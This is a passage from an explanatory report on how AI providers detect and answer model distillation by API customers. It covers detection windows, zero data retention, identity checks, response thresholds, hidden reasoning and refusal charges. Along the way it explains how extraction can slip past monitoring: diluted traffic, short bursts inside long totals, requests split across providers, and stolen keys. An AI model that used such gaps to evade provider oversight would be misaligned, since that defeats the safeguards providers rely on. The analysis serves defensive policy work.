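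OpenAI lets customers share such material when they appeal, but OpenAI has no copy to compare it with, so a dishonest customer could invent a harmless set of prompts. If the usage records cover individual requests, they offer a partial check, because an invented set would have to match the time and token count of each of the 300,000 requests. That would be a lot of work, though software could do it. Tetali leads a team at OpenAI that builds systems to check safety without routine human access, and lists appeals among the challenges for such systems in *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

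### Comparing windows without keeping the requests

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information over time. That information doesn't have to be the prompts. The rest of this method is an inference from the mathematics, and no provider has announced using it.

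Liu and colleagues' detector scores a window by the average similarity between requests, which seems to require comparing every pair. A standard shortcut avoids this. As each request $w_a$ arrives, the provider turns it into a list of numbers $\varphi(w_a)$, chosen so that multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives roughly the similarity $k$ of the two requests. It adds the list to a running total $S$ and throws away both the list and the text. After $n$ requests, the average similarity within the window is

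$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b} k(w_a,w_b) \approx \frac{\lVert S\rVert^2 - n}{n(n-1)}, \qquad S=\sum_{a=1}^{n}\varphi(w_a)$$

where $\lVert S\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of the entries in $S$.

For example, two requests with the lists (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Their total is (1.6, 0.8), whose squared entries add up to 2.56 + 0.64 = 3.2. The formula gives the same similarity, (3.2 − 2) / 2 = 0.6, from the total alone. The provider can compare the window with past traffic the same way, using one total for each past batch.

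The shortcut itself should reduce accuracy only slightly if the provider also uses it to set the threshold. The time needed to fill a window is a bigger problem. An account that sends two requests a second fills a window of 1,500 requests in 12.5 minutes, so the provider needs to keep the total only briefly, but slower accounts take days or weeks. A provider that isn't willing to keep a total that long could use smaller windows, but Liu and colleagues' detector missed almost all diluted attacks when a window held only 100 requests.

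Totals over very long periods, by contrast, can hide a short burst of extraction. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the requests is extraction and the rest resembles past traffic, the expected score is $\varepsilon^2$ times the score for pure extraction. Suppose pure extraction would score 0.40, and a customer sends only extraction requests on one day of a 30-day month in which every day is equally busy. The month's total then scores 0.40 / 30², or about 0.0004. Larger totals fluctuate less, so the provider can lower its threshold somewhat, but not enough to offset the drop in score. Daily totals would be better for a busy account.

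The detector also needs a reference set of past traffic that the provider trusts. If the provider may not keep the text or the totals of zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers, it has to build that set from other customers' traffic. Hospital notes and draft contracts will look unusual compared with general office work and code, so false positives would be most common among ZDR customers, whose prompts nobody may read to check whether a flag was wrong.

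It is also unclear whether a ZDR agreement permits running totals. Both companies already hold data derived from prompts for a short time to answer repeated requests faster. OpenAI may keep the model's internal representation of a prompt for up to 24 hours, and Anthropic keeps similar representations in memory along with hashes (short codes computed from the text). But Anthropic classes its message threads as outside ZDR, even though it holds them only in memory, encrypted, for at most an hour after their last use. By that standard, a provider under ZDR couldn't hold the text of 1,500 requests until the window is full. Running totals reveal much less than the text, but the companies allow the existing caches because they speed up responses, and a law firm might reasonably object to monitoring it hadn't agreed to.

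### Stricter rules for the newest models

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, even for customers who have ZDR for its other models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the corresponding versions of Claude Mythos. Customers can limit the change to one workspace and keep ZDR elsewhere.

Anthropic's stated reasons for storing prompts concern other kinds of misuse. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the examples of espionage, data extortion and attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets past the safeguards. The stored text could also help detect extraction, but only on Covered Models. Claude Opus 5.5 isn't one of them, so an approved customer can still use it with ZDR.

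On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule. According to Gogia, Anthropic wanted to hold enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the evidence and the provider to keep only the alert.

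The contrast soon faded when, on 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which also let customers keep the text in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Eligible customers could use Fable with ordinary ZDR until EFS was ready. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change, because the 30-day rule remains the default and EFS customers still store their data, but in their own cloud. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that EFS entered public beta in November.

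Both systems restore some of the ability to compare activity over time that ZDR removes, but neither company lists distillation as a target. EFS looks for stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and it sends alerts to the customer's security team. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. This works when someone uses a customer's stolen key to harvest answers, because the customer wants to stop it. But if the customer is the one distilling the model, its own security team receives the alerts. OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI also receives a signal that it can use for enforcement.

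OpenAI's Safety Retention rule also lets it withdraw ZDR from particular customers on particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation of its policies or the customer's agreement, and let people review it. Since the agreement bans training competing models, this review could cover flagged extraction once the rule is in force. It's less clear that extraction alone would count as a severe risk. OpenAI must also notify the customer in writing beforehand, which gives honest customers a chance to move confidential work elsewhere but also lets distillers stop before retention begins.

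A milder version lets OpenAI keep a customer's content in encrypted logs that people review only if the law requires it. OpenAI could then compare content across days, but an analyst still couldn't read the physics problems.

### What regulated customers object to

While designing EFS, Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including large US banks, healthcare companies and law firms. It found that they generally understood why a provider might want to store data, but that many in regulated industries had difficulty using a model that required it. To let another company hold sensitive data, they had to notify their own clients and change contracts. They also wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own employees, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports.

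In a statement that Anthropic published, Wells Fargo welcomed an arrangement in which the bank keeps custody of its logs while Anthropic runs the detection. Anthropic chose the statements it published to promote a product, so they aren't a neutral survey, but the obligations they describe are real. A lawyer, for example, may breach a duty of confidentiality by letting an outsider read a client's papers, even if the outsider is only looking for signs of distillation.

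The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts storing such data and requires a legal basis for it, but doesn't ban it. CX Today is therefore wrong to report that storage violates the regulation and other privacy frameworks. US health law also restricts storage without banning it. Under a separate arrangement for patient data, Anthropic may retain the data, protected by encryption, access controls and audit logs, instead of deleting it immediately. So a legal duty of confidentiality doesn't always require ZDR. Some customers need it because of promises to their own clients, and others prefer it because data that nobody stores can't leak.

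### Cloud platforms and resellers

Many companies use a model through a cloud platform, and their choice of platform determines who can see the text. Anthropic processes the data itself on Claude Platform on AWS, Microsoft Foundry and one of the two versions of Claude on Google Cloud. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version, the cloud company processes the data. The 30-day rule for Covered Models also applies to these two services, but the stored text stays in the cloud company's environment. With EFS, Amazon or Google also runs the safeguards on them.

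The cloud company probably also knows the customer better, since it sends the bills and may have done so for years. That can help an honest customer, because Amazon might see at once that an account sending many physics problems belongs to a publisher whose website it has hosted since 2015. But Amazon has less reason than Anthropic to worry about a rival copying Claude, and Anthropic doesn't process the text.

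A distiller could also split its requests across providers without hiding its identity. Suppose it sends 100,000 requests each through Anthropic's own API, Bedrock and Google. Each company would see only a third of the 300,000 requests unless they shared information. They could do that without exchanging prompts, for example by sharing the names of banned companies or the number of requests per customer. ZDR doesn't rule out such sharing, because it covers content, but contracts and privacy law may limit it. What Amazon and Google pass on to Anthropic isn't public.

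When requests come through a reseller or aggregator, the provider may receive the text but know only the reseller, which has the end users' names. OpenAI recommends that developers include a safety identifier in each request to help it detect abuse. OpenAI's *Safety checks* gives the example "user_123456", which identifies a user without naming them. Anthropic has a related feature, user profiles, which contain information about a customer's own customers but no prompts or answers.

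Such labels are useful even under ZDR. If a reseller's 2,000 end users send 1.5 million requests a month, each sends an average of 750. A provider that sees one label on 400,000 of those requests can ask the reseller about that user and leave the other 1,999 alone. This works only if the reseller is honest and keeps the same label for each user. A reseller network built on fraudulent accounts would have no reason to cooperate.

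Extraction is hardest to see when a reseller itself has ZDR, because the provider can neither read the prompts later nor identify who wrote them. OpenAI makes customers with ZDR responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, but this doesn't help OpenAI see whether those customers do so. Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude extend its temporary ZDR option to their own business customers, under terms it agrees with each product's maker.

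### Does ZDR shelter distillers?

A zero data retention (ZDR) account is attractive to a distiller because nobody can inspect its content later, but it is harder to get than an ordinary account. A fraudulent customer would have to apply and pass a review, which lets the provider check its identity before agreeing not to store the content. Anthropic attributed the campaigns it disclosed in February to fraudulent accounts and resellers, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a case that depended on ZDR. This is weak reassurance, since they would be least likely to notice extraction through a ZDR account.

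Providers shouldn't treat zero data retention (ZDR) as a sign of extraction in itself. Besides hospitals and banks, many companies have an exemption because of where they want their data stored. For example, OpenAI requires approval for Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR before a customer can store data in Canada, Japan or India. Treating these accounts as suspect would flag many ordinary businesses, and the provider would have little evidence to clear them.

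The arguments for confidentiality are stronger for work that involves patients, clients or unpublished accounts than for an entire company. Providers can already treat the two differently. OpenAI lets approved customers set retention by project, and Anthropic lets them turn on 30-day storage for a single workspace. A provider could therefore grant zero data retention for a stated purpose and an expected volume. An insurer, for example, could get it for its claims letters. If that project later sent ten times as many requests as there were letters, the provider would have a reason to ask why, without having read any of them.

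## Checking a flagged customer before acting

Asking a flagged customer for an explanation takes little effort, but a provider can judge the answer better if it has already checked its own records. A sensible order is to confirm who the customer is, compare the traffic with the customer's stated purpose, look for links to other flagged accounts, and then question the customer.

On 24 November 2026, an anonymous poster on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, asked how a company can prove that it isn't distilling. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the poster's claim that Anthropic had accused the company of collecting Claude's answers to train a model and given it 24 hours to show otherwise. The poster said the company trains no models, and suspected that the accusation was prompted by its automated tests, which run every time it changes its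 AI settings. Nobody has confirmed this account. The poster didn't publish Anthropic's message or write again in the thread, and Anthropic hadn't commented two days later. Still, any company that tests its software this way could have to answer the same question.

### Whose requests they are

Requests on a customer's account don't always come from the customer. A customer's software identifies itself with an API key, which works much like a password, so anyone who copies the key can send requests in the customer's name. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. In other break-ins, attackers took a company's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Those attackers weren't distilling Claude, but a stolen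 key would also suit a distiller, because the provider would blame the key's owner.

Several people in the Hacker News thread guessed that this had happened to the poster's company. Cornelißen finds the guess plausible and advises any accused customer to check whether the usage fits its own operations and to replace its keys. Replacing them also gives the provider a test. If the suspicious requests stop while the customer's normal work continues, someone else was probably using the old key. If the same templates appear under the new key an hour later, the customer's own software is probably sending them, unless the thief is still inside its systems. Anthropic's terms make customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, so a customer can be responsible for requests it didn't send.

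### Comparing the traffic and looking for links

The poster's explanation is easy to test. If the company changed its AI settings 14 times in November, the provider should see 14 bursts of requests, each soon after a change and each containing mostly the same questions. A distiller would gain little from asking the same 2,000 questions 14 times. The company can show when it changed the settings by providing its own logs and the dated history of its test code, which Cornelißen recommends keeping for such disputes. A customer could forge these records, but they would have to match request times that only the provider has recorded in full.

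A provider looks for links among its own accounts first, where the best evidence is an undisclosed shared card or template, and can then check with other companies. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a US House subcommittee, describes a voluntary agreement under which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats to their models. Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, also asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows such companies to tell each other. Antitrust law is relevant because a customer refused by all six competitors would have few other providers to choose from. A match at another company is a reason to examine an account more closely, but it isn't independent confirmation if both companies flagged the same repeated template.

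The analyst should save the evidence before the provider deletes it, usually after 30 days. Saving a random sample of a few hundred requests on the first day protects both the provider and the customer, because the sample includes harmless requests as well as suspicious ones. The file should also record what the customer said, who checked it and how, and any evidence in the customer's favour.

### Which answers can be verified

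| What the customer claims | What the provider can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| It is a registered company | Official registers and tax numbers | What it does with the answers |
| It runs a benchmark | Published scores, the questions, the dates of the runs | Whether it also trains on the answers |
| It has a product in use | The product, and whether its user numbers fit the traffic | Requests that the product doesn't explain |
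| It tests its own app after each change | Dated test code, matched to bursts of requests | Little, if the dates match |
| It makes data for a client | Confirmation from the client | What the client trains |
| Somebody stole its key | Whether the traffic stops when the key changes | How long the thief had access |
| It won't train a rival model | Nothing at the time | The whole question |

The provider can't verify a customer's promise not to train a competing model, because the training would happen on computers the provider doesn't control. At most, it may learn that the promise was false if the customer later releases such a model. The promise is still worth getting in writing, because a customer that misunderstood the terms has a chance to say so, and one that knowingly gives a false answer weakens its legal position.

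A customer that can't prove its innocence may still be honest. In the earlier example, a detector flags 135 distillers' accounts and 900 honest ones. Suppose the provider asks each customer for evidence that the provider can check, and 80 percent of the honest customers can supply it, while 5 percent of the distillers manage to fake it. About 180 honest customers and 128 distillers would fail, so only 42 percent of the customers that fail would be distillers.

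A short deadline makes this worse. If half of the honest customers can't find the right person and the right logs within 24 hours, 450 of them fail along with the 128 distillers, and the share of distillers among those who fail drops to 22 percent. These percentages are invented, but silence is a poor sign of guilt whenever honest customers often miss the deadline.

How much a provider risks by waiting for a customer's reply depends on how many requests the customer sends. Cornelißen reports that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million requests made between May and July 2026, with a peak of almost 3 million a day. At the peak rate, a customer would collect about 20 million answers during a week's wait, so a provider could reasonably insist on a reply by the next day. It has no such reason to hurry a company whose tests send a few thousand requests at a time.

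### What the identity checks require

OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025 as a condition for using its more advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The company now has separate checks for businesses and for people, and may require either or both. OpenAI tells businesses to prepare their exact legal name, address, official documents and a description of their activities or intended use, according to its *API Organization Verification*. It may also ask for a tax or registration number, and may compare all these details with official records. People must present an original government-issued ID from a supported country and sometimes take a selfie.

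According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company, Persona, checks identities for "a few use cases". Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and the person acting for them shows a physical identity document and may have to take a selfie.

OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation. This limit does more against extraction than checking any single document, because a network of 20,000 fraudulent accounts would need 20,000 different identities wherever the check applies. But it also stops a consultant from verifying API accounts for three small clients. Neither company can tell from a passport what a customer will do with a million answers, and a distiller with a properly registered business would pass.

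The checks also shut out some honest people. Both companies refuse digital identity documents, which excludes anyone who has no physical one to hand. A volunteer group that runs a benchmark may have no registration number. Both companies also refuse student cards. Most students could show a passport or a driving licence instead, but these confirm a doctoral student's name without showing that the student works at a university, which is what matters to an analyst.

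Some people fail identity verification for reasons unrelated to honesty. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user called ryanlldridge described submitting a screen capture of an identity document instead of a photograph of the document itself. OpenAI rejected it, and the site then displayed a message that verification wasn't available to the organisation. In another thread, *"Organization could not be verified"*, a paying customer tried a passport, a driving licence and a national identity card, but kept getting a message that the session had expired.

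OpenAI doesn't allow anyone to override a result manually and won't give further details of a decision. Some customers may retry or appeal, and those who fail keep the access they already had. Anthropic offers several attempts, then a form for contacting its staff, who can look at the records that Persona holds. Anthropic's approach is more useful for an extraction inquiry because those records may show why a check failed. The cause could be a blurred photograph or a forged passport, and an analyst who can't tell which shouldn't count the failure against the customer.

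In February 2026, Anthropic announced stricter checks on educational, security research and start-up accounts but didn't specify what they involve. Students, independent researchers and new companies have the least paperwork to show, so any added requirement will be harder for them to meet than for a bank.

### Arrangements made before the traffic starts

A benchmark team could avoid most of this by telling the provider in advance which account it will use, which models it will test, the dates and the number of requests. For the earlier benchmark run, which takes 360,000 requests including grading, the two sides might agree on 400,000 to allow for failed runs. The provider would then ask questions only if the account went well past that number or started sending something else. The customer can also keep separate keys for production, testing and benchmarks, as Cornelißen suggests, so that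 an alarm about one doesn't stop the others.

Evaluators have a good reason to dislike this arrangement, since a provider that knows which account produces a public leaderboard could give that account better service than ordinary customers get. They can guard against this by running a small part of the benchmark through an ordinary account and comparing the scores. They could also tell the provider only the size and dates of the run beforehand, and share the questions afterwards.

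Anthropic and OpenAI already run access programmes for security research. Meserole names Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which help trusted security specialists use the companies' models to find and repair weaknesses in software. Participants have dealt with the company before their use is flagged, so an analyst knows whom to contact. But because these programmes exist to secure other people's software, they are little help to someone who wants to measure the model itself or criticise the company that sells it.

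Longpre and colleagues made a broader proposal in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), where red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who evaluate a model in good faith and in the public interest, as long as they follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect the same research from account termination. In their view, the most important condition is that companies shouldn't have "sole discretion" over what counts as good faith, which Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves at the time.

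The technical safe harbour matters more than the legal one for a researcher suspected of extraction, because losing an account in the middle of a study ends the study even if nobody sues. But it would also attract distillers. Anthropic found fraudulent accounts in its security research programmes, and a rule that protected anyone who claimed to be evaluating Claude would give distillers another excuse. Somebody therefore has to judge good faith, and neither the provider nor an outside reviewer can do that well alone. The provider can see the traffic but has an interest in the outcome, while an outside reviewer could read the research plan and check who the researchers are.

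Since 2024 the companies have done more to admit chosen specialists than to give up the power to judge. Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber serve people the companies already trust. Both companies still make the decisions themselves under their published verification rules, and at Anthropic an internal team also hears appeals from people who think they were wrongly banned. The proposal might also fail to cover some useful work, since a strict reader could decide that training student models, as Allouah and colleagues did, goes beyond evaluation.

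### When the customer is a competitor

In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Anthropic knew who the customer was, and the dispute was entirely about OpenAI's purpose in using the API. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, dates the announcement to 1 August and reports that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to test GPT-5 before its release.

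WIRED had described a wider set of uses. According to The Decoder's summary of its report, *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding, creative writing and safety-related prompts about subjects such as self-harm and defamation. WIRED's sources said the results helped OpenAI adjust its models where needed, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

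Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, replied that evaluating other companies' systems is standard in the industry, and called the decision disappointing because OpenAI's API remained open to Anthropic. Christopher Nulty, an Anthropic spokesperson, said the company would continue to give OpenAI access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations".

The exception for safety evaluations overlaps with the ban on building competing products, since OpenAI can use what it learns from an evaluation to improve GPT. Neither spokesperson's published statement mentions training on Claude's answers, so the dispute is less an example of extraction than of how little a provider can verify once a competitor has the results.

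A provider that wants to keep an exception for competitors' evaluations can at least separate the accounts. One account would run agreed test sets in agreed volumes. The competitor's engineers would use another for their coding tools, which the provider could close without stopping the tests. The competitor could still learn from the test scores, but that risk comes with allowing any evaluation, and it does much less harm than banning rivals from testing each other's models for safety.

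### Two million requests from an unknown start-up

Suppose a start-up with no public product sends 2 million requests in ten days, all from one template, and says it is making synthetic data for a customer-service model. That is fewer requests than Alibaba sent on its busiest day, but far more than Anthropic counted in DeepSeek's whole campaign. The customer-service purpose doesn't rule out extraction, because the NSA, CISA and FBI list customer-service dialogue among the things Alibaba distilled.

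A company that makes synthetic data for a model normally trains the model on it, so the start-up has also admitted to distillation by giving this explanation. The provider now only has to find out whether the start-up is telling the truth about the model and whether the contract allows that model.

The start-up passes the identity check. It registered eight months ago, its director's passport is genuine, and its requests come from a server it rents in its own name. A front company for someone distilling the model could pass the same check, so the analyst examines the traffic next.

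The template asks for a conversation between a customer and a support agent, and has slots for the industry, the problem and the customer's mood. The start-up used 50 industries, 200 problems and 20 moods, and asked for ten versions of each combination:

$$50 \times 200 \times 20 \times 10 = 2{,}000{,}000$$

This explains the total and shows that the job will end. To check for other material, the analyst reads 300 requests chosen at random and finds only customer service. But if 1 percent of the requests were about something else, a sample of 300 would still miss all of them about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). One percent of 2 million is 20,000 requests, and researchers have trained student models on 4,000 answers. The analyst should therefore also use software to compare every stored request with the template. In this example, all of them match, and no other account uses the template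 or the start-up's card.

The start-up says it has a single client, but a single client would hardly need conversations from 50 industries, so the analyst asks who the client is, what the model will do and who will be able to use it. The start-up names a company that runs call centres for other businesses, and says the model will draft replies for its staff. The call-centre company's website, which is several years old, lists clients in dozens of industries. The analyst phones the company on a number from the official company register, and a manager there confirms the project and sends the contract.

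On this evidence, the provider should leave the account open and close the extraction inquiry, provided that its terms allow the model. It still has to decide whether a tool for drafting call-centre replies competes with something it sells. If it can't name such a product, it should give written permission for this client and this purpose, and ask again if the start-up sends much more than 2 million requests or departs from its template. If it can name one, it should refuse permission and explain why. Because the customer answered honestly, the provider would have no grounds to treat this contract disagreement as fraud.

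If the call centre's manager had never heard of the start-up, the provider would have caught the start-up lying about the one fact that justified the 50 industries. If the start-up had refused to name its client because of a confidentiality agreement, the analyst would have learned little, because honest suppliers routinely sign such agreements. The client could then have contacted the provider directly, without the start-up disclosing anything.

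### Who gets to register

Critics of advance registration can object that it favours established institutions, because an independent researcher doesn't have a well-known university's legal department, registration number and perhaps contact at the provider. They can also object that it lets providers choose their own critics, since an independent researcher who has just published an embarrassing result about a provider's model has to apply to that same provider.

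Registration can hurt honest customers who never apply. In the example with 135 distillers and 900 honest customers among the flagged accounts, suppose 600 of the honest customers register and the provider clears them in advance. Distillers then make up 31 percent of the remaining 435 accounts, up from 13 percent. An analyst now has more reason to suspect the 300 unregistered honest customers, even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

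Customers would also be treated unequally without registration. An analyst who sees a famous university's name on a flagged account will probably give it the benefit of the doubt. An unknown researcher may gain more from a written agreement on volume and purpose, because it still applies when a different analyst reviews the account. The objection about unequal treatment therefore applies most to programmes whose members the provider chooses, and less to registration open to anyone who meets published criteria.

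Even with open registration, the provider still decides who meets the criteria. Longpre and colleagues' condition would help, because an outside reviewer could overrule a provider that rejected a critic for the wrong reasons. Providers could also publish how many applications they refuse and what kinds of applicants they turn down. They could let anyone run small studies without registering, because a researcher who needs 5,000 answers to show that a model gives bad medical advice shouldn't have to ask its maker first.

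## Choosing a response: warn, limit, block, alter or ban

After checking a flagged customer, a provider is often still unsure whether the traffic is extraction. It can ask the customer another question, slow the account down, refuse some requests or close the account. Some of these responses would harm an innocent customer much more than others, so they require stronger evidence.

### How sure a provider should be

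Let $p$ be the probability that the customer is extracting, $B$ the harm that a response prevents if so, and $H$ the harm it does to the customer if not. On average the response does more good than harm when

$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that questioning a customer prevents 20 units of harm if the customer is a distiller, because some distillers give up once noticed, and causes 1 unit of harm if the customer is honest. Questioning is then worthwhile when the probability that the customer is a distiller is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. A usage cap that prevents 40 units and causes 10 is worthwhile above 20 percent, and a ban that prevents 90 and causes 900 is worthwhile above about 91 percent.

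In the earlier example with 300,000 accounts, distillers made up 13 percent of the accounts flagged by the first test and 73 percent of those that also failed the second. On these numbers, the provider should question everyone the first test flags and cap the accounts that fail both, but shouldn't ban any yet. $H$ is the hardest number to get right. The customer bears most of that harm, so a provider that counts only its own losses will ban too readily.

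| Response | What an honest customer loses | Evidence the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | An hour or two | One unexplained signal |
| Warn | The same, and some peace of mind | A specific rule the traffic may break |
| Cap usage | Time, especially on large jobs | A substantial chance of extraction |
| Summarise reasoning | Sight of how the model got there | None about the customer, if it applies to everyone |
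| Block single requests | Those answers, and sometimes their price | A request that itself appears to break a rule |
| Answer with a weaker, named model | Quality | The same as for a block |
| Alter answers without notice | Any assurance that the data are sound | At least as much as for a ban |
| Suspend | All access, for a time | Strong evidence, or heavy traffic that can't wait |
| Ban | All access | Near certainty, after a chance to reply |

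The order is only rough. Most customers would rather have a weaker model's answer than none, but a benchmark team would rather have none, because the weaker answer could end up in its scores. Altered answers may also harm customers who publish their results more than a suspension would, because they might not notice the changes.

### Warnings and caps

An honest publisher can change or explain a prompt template if the provider's warning names the template and the clause it may violate, but not if the warning only mentions "suspicious activity". Naming the template also tells a distiller which one the provider noticed, but a distiller would learn that from a ban too.

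Caps mostly slow down customers who use a single account. The benchmark run of 180,000 requests takes 25 hours at two requests per second, and more than ten days at a tenth of that speed. Caps do little against a campaign spread over thousands of accounts, like the one OpenAI found in July. They are more useful while the provider waits for a large customer to reply. At the peak rate Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, cutting usage to a tenth would reduce the number of answers collected in a week from about 20 million to 2 million.

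许 reports that Anthropic sets tighter limits for accounts that repeatedly try to extract Claude's reasoning. This is fairer than a volume cap because it depends on what the customer asks for. However, software repeats mistakes much faster than people do. A person whose request fails three times will probably stop and reword it, while a batch job with a wrongly flagged template can collect 120 refusals in a minute. A provider could treat that job as one mistake by counting distinct templates instead of refused requests.

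### Summarising everyone's reasoning

A provider can also make extraction less useful without first identifying suspects. No setting on Anthropic's API returns Claude's raw reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. Developers can get a summary, but on the newest models they have to request it.

Anthropic's case for this rests on a comparison of student models, which it trained on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Training on the full reasoning produced a score of 80.4 percent (402 problems solved), while training on summaries produced 71.8 percent (359 problems).

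The comparison shows that full reasoning is the better training material, but gives little indication of how much a student can still learn from the summaries. That depends on the student's score before training, which the paper doesn't give. If the student started at 60 percent, training on the summaries added 11.8 points, more than half of the 20.4 added by training on full reasoning. If it started at 70 percent, the summaries added only 1.8 points, compared with 10.4 for full reasoning.

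OpenAI found a similar difference on cybersecurity tasks when it trained the same base model once on exact reasoning traces and once on summaries with final answers. The exact traces generally gave higher scores, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. O’Shei reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) that the comparison included some light reinforcement learning. This matters because Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that some defences that seem effective right after distillation fail after further training.

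When a provider hides a model's reasoning, honest customers lose several things, including the ability to check their bills. Anthropic charges for all the reasoning Claude produces, whether or not it returns a summary. If Claude writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer, the customer pays for 5,200 output tokens but sees only 500 if the summary is 300 tokens long.

The summary also comes from a different model. Suppose Claude first multiplies 180 by 2.5 in the train problem, gets an absurd 450 km/h, and corrects itself by dividing. A summary might mention only the division, which is enough for most users, but a researcher studying how models catch their own errors needs to see the mistake too.

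O'Shei objects that operators use an agent's reasoning to notice when the agent has stopped following orders, ideally before it does something destructive. O'Shei concedes that written reasoning isn't always reliable, and operators can still watch what an agent does with its tools. Anthropic also says its summaries keep the key ideas. Losing the full traces therefore affects people who study reasoning more than those who supervise agents, and a provider could reduce the loss by giving vetted researchers access to them.

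### Checks on returned reasoning

Anthropic's API also sends developers an encrypted copy of Claude's full reasoning, in what the company calls a thinking block. The developer's software can't read the block, but returns it with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. For API accounts created since 31 August 2026, the API checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the request fails.

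Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the check applies to new accounts on Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The company started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. A start-up that opened an account in September therefore had to comply from its first day. It had little existing code of its own to rewrite, but it may have built its product on other people's code.

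Many legitimate programs edit earlier messages. Long conversations are expensive because the software resends the whole history with every new message, so developers often replace older messages with a summary. Anthropic thinks this practice, called compaction, is probably the most common reason integrations have to change. Other programs insert reminders into the conversation or change the available tools halfway through a task.

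Anthropic now offers its own versions of compaction and tool changes that pass the check, both in beta. A developer can also tell the API to drop the affected reasoning and continue. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap, because Claude may have to redo that reasoning, which can significantly increase the customer's output tokens.

On four of its models, Anthropic also ties each thinking block to the account that created it. Accounts in the same organisation can share blocks, but two universities working together might not be able to. If they can't, and one passes a half-finished conversation to the other, the API drops the reasoning without returning an error. The researchers could easily miss this and compare answers Claude gave with its earlier reasoning to answers it gave without it. But the restriction protects customers whose transcripts leak, because the reasoning may contain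 private information.

### Blocked requests and who pays for them

When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request, the response includes a category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists two categories related to extraction, one for requests that Claude reproduce its internal reasoning and one for requests for help developing competing AI models.

In June, Anthropic didn't charge for requests it refused before Claude had produced any output, or count them towards the customer's usage limits, according to Spokes Wiki's *Claude API*, a set of third-party notes. Such refusals now count towards the limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for them in both of these categories and in biology, but not in cybersecurity or for general harms. Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it applies them only where it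 measures false positives below 0.1 percent.

Anthropic warns that harmless machine learning work can trigger the category for competing models. It gives no such warning for the reasoning category, though the common triggers it lists look quite ordinary. They include a scratchpad that the model fills in before answering and a field called "reasoning" in a structured response. Developers use both to get better answers or to see why a model chose a label. The legal researchers' prompt to their teacher model would probably have triggered the reasoning category as well.

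Customers can still ask Claude for a short explanation or for the evidence behind a result. Anthropic advises them to reword a blocked prompt and to contact support if that fails too. This is easy for someone entering prompts by hand, but a team that runs a job overnight may not find out until morning that most of it failed.

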